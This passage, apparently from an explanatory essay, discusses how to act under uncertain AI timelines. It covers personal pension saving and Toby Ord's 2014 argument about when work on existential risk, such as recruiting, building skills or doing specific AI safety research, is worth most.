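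Many private decisions are similar. A 40-year-old might wonder whether to keep paying into a pension when the singularity could come before she retires. If it does, her savings may be worthless or unnecessary, and she will have gone without some holidays for nothing. If it doesn't and she has saved nothing, she may spend decades in poverty. Because the second loss is much larger, even a 50 per cent chance of the singularity by then is a poor reason to stop saving, and moving the median forecast ten years either way would rarely change that.

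### Which work belongs early

Ord's 2014 paper for the Global Priorities Project, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, examines when an hour of work against existential risk is worth most. One reason to wait is that people see distant threats poorly. Someone who spends a decade on a particular AI safety problem may later find that it was the wrong problem, or that others would have solved it anyway. Ord thought that research on a specific problem, if done too early, could be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

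Other kinds of work are worth more when people do them early. A movement heading in the wrong direction should find out before it trains hundreds of specialists for the wrong task. People who acquire skills or influence sooner can use them for longer. Money and supporters can also multiply, and Ord estimated that one hour spent recruiting others might lead to a hundred hours of work later. These resources are less likely to be wasted on the wrong problem, because people can use them for whatever turns out to matter most.

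Research that has to proceed in stages may also need an early start. Even with more builders, the tenth floor of a skyscraper can't go up before the ninth, and some safety research may likewise depend on a long series of earlier results. Ord was least sure about this argument because he didn't know how many years ahead such research would need to begin. He also accepted that some early research could be worthwhile to check whether a risk is real or to persuade other academics to take it seriously.

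In 2014 he relied on surveys in which the median date for human-level AI was 2040 or 2050, 25 to 35 years away. He therefore suggested spending the next decade mainly on finding the right direction, improving skills and attracting support, and leaving most of the specific research for later. That decade has passed, and his own median date is now about twelve years away. By his reasoning, more effort should now go to specific research.

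If the event came in 2088, fifty years after his median, building up resources would again deserve more of the effort. Money that earns 3 per cent a year after inflation grows by a factor of 1.4 in twelve years and by a factor of 6 in 62 years. But a foundation that saved everything for 2088 would have funded nothing if AI arrived in 2031, and one that spent everything by 2031 could not pay for any research after that.
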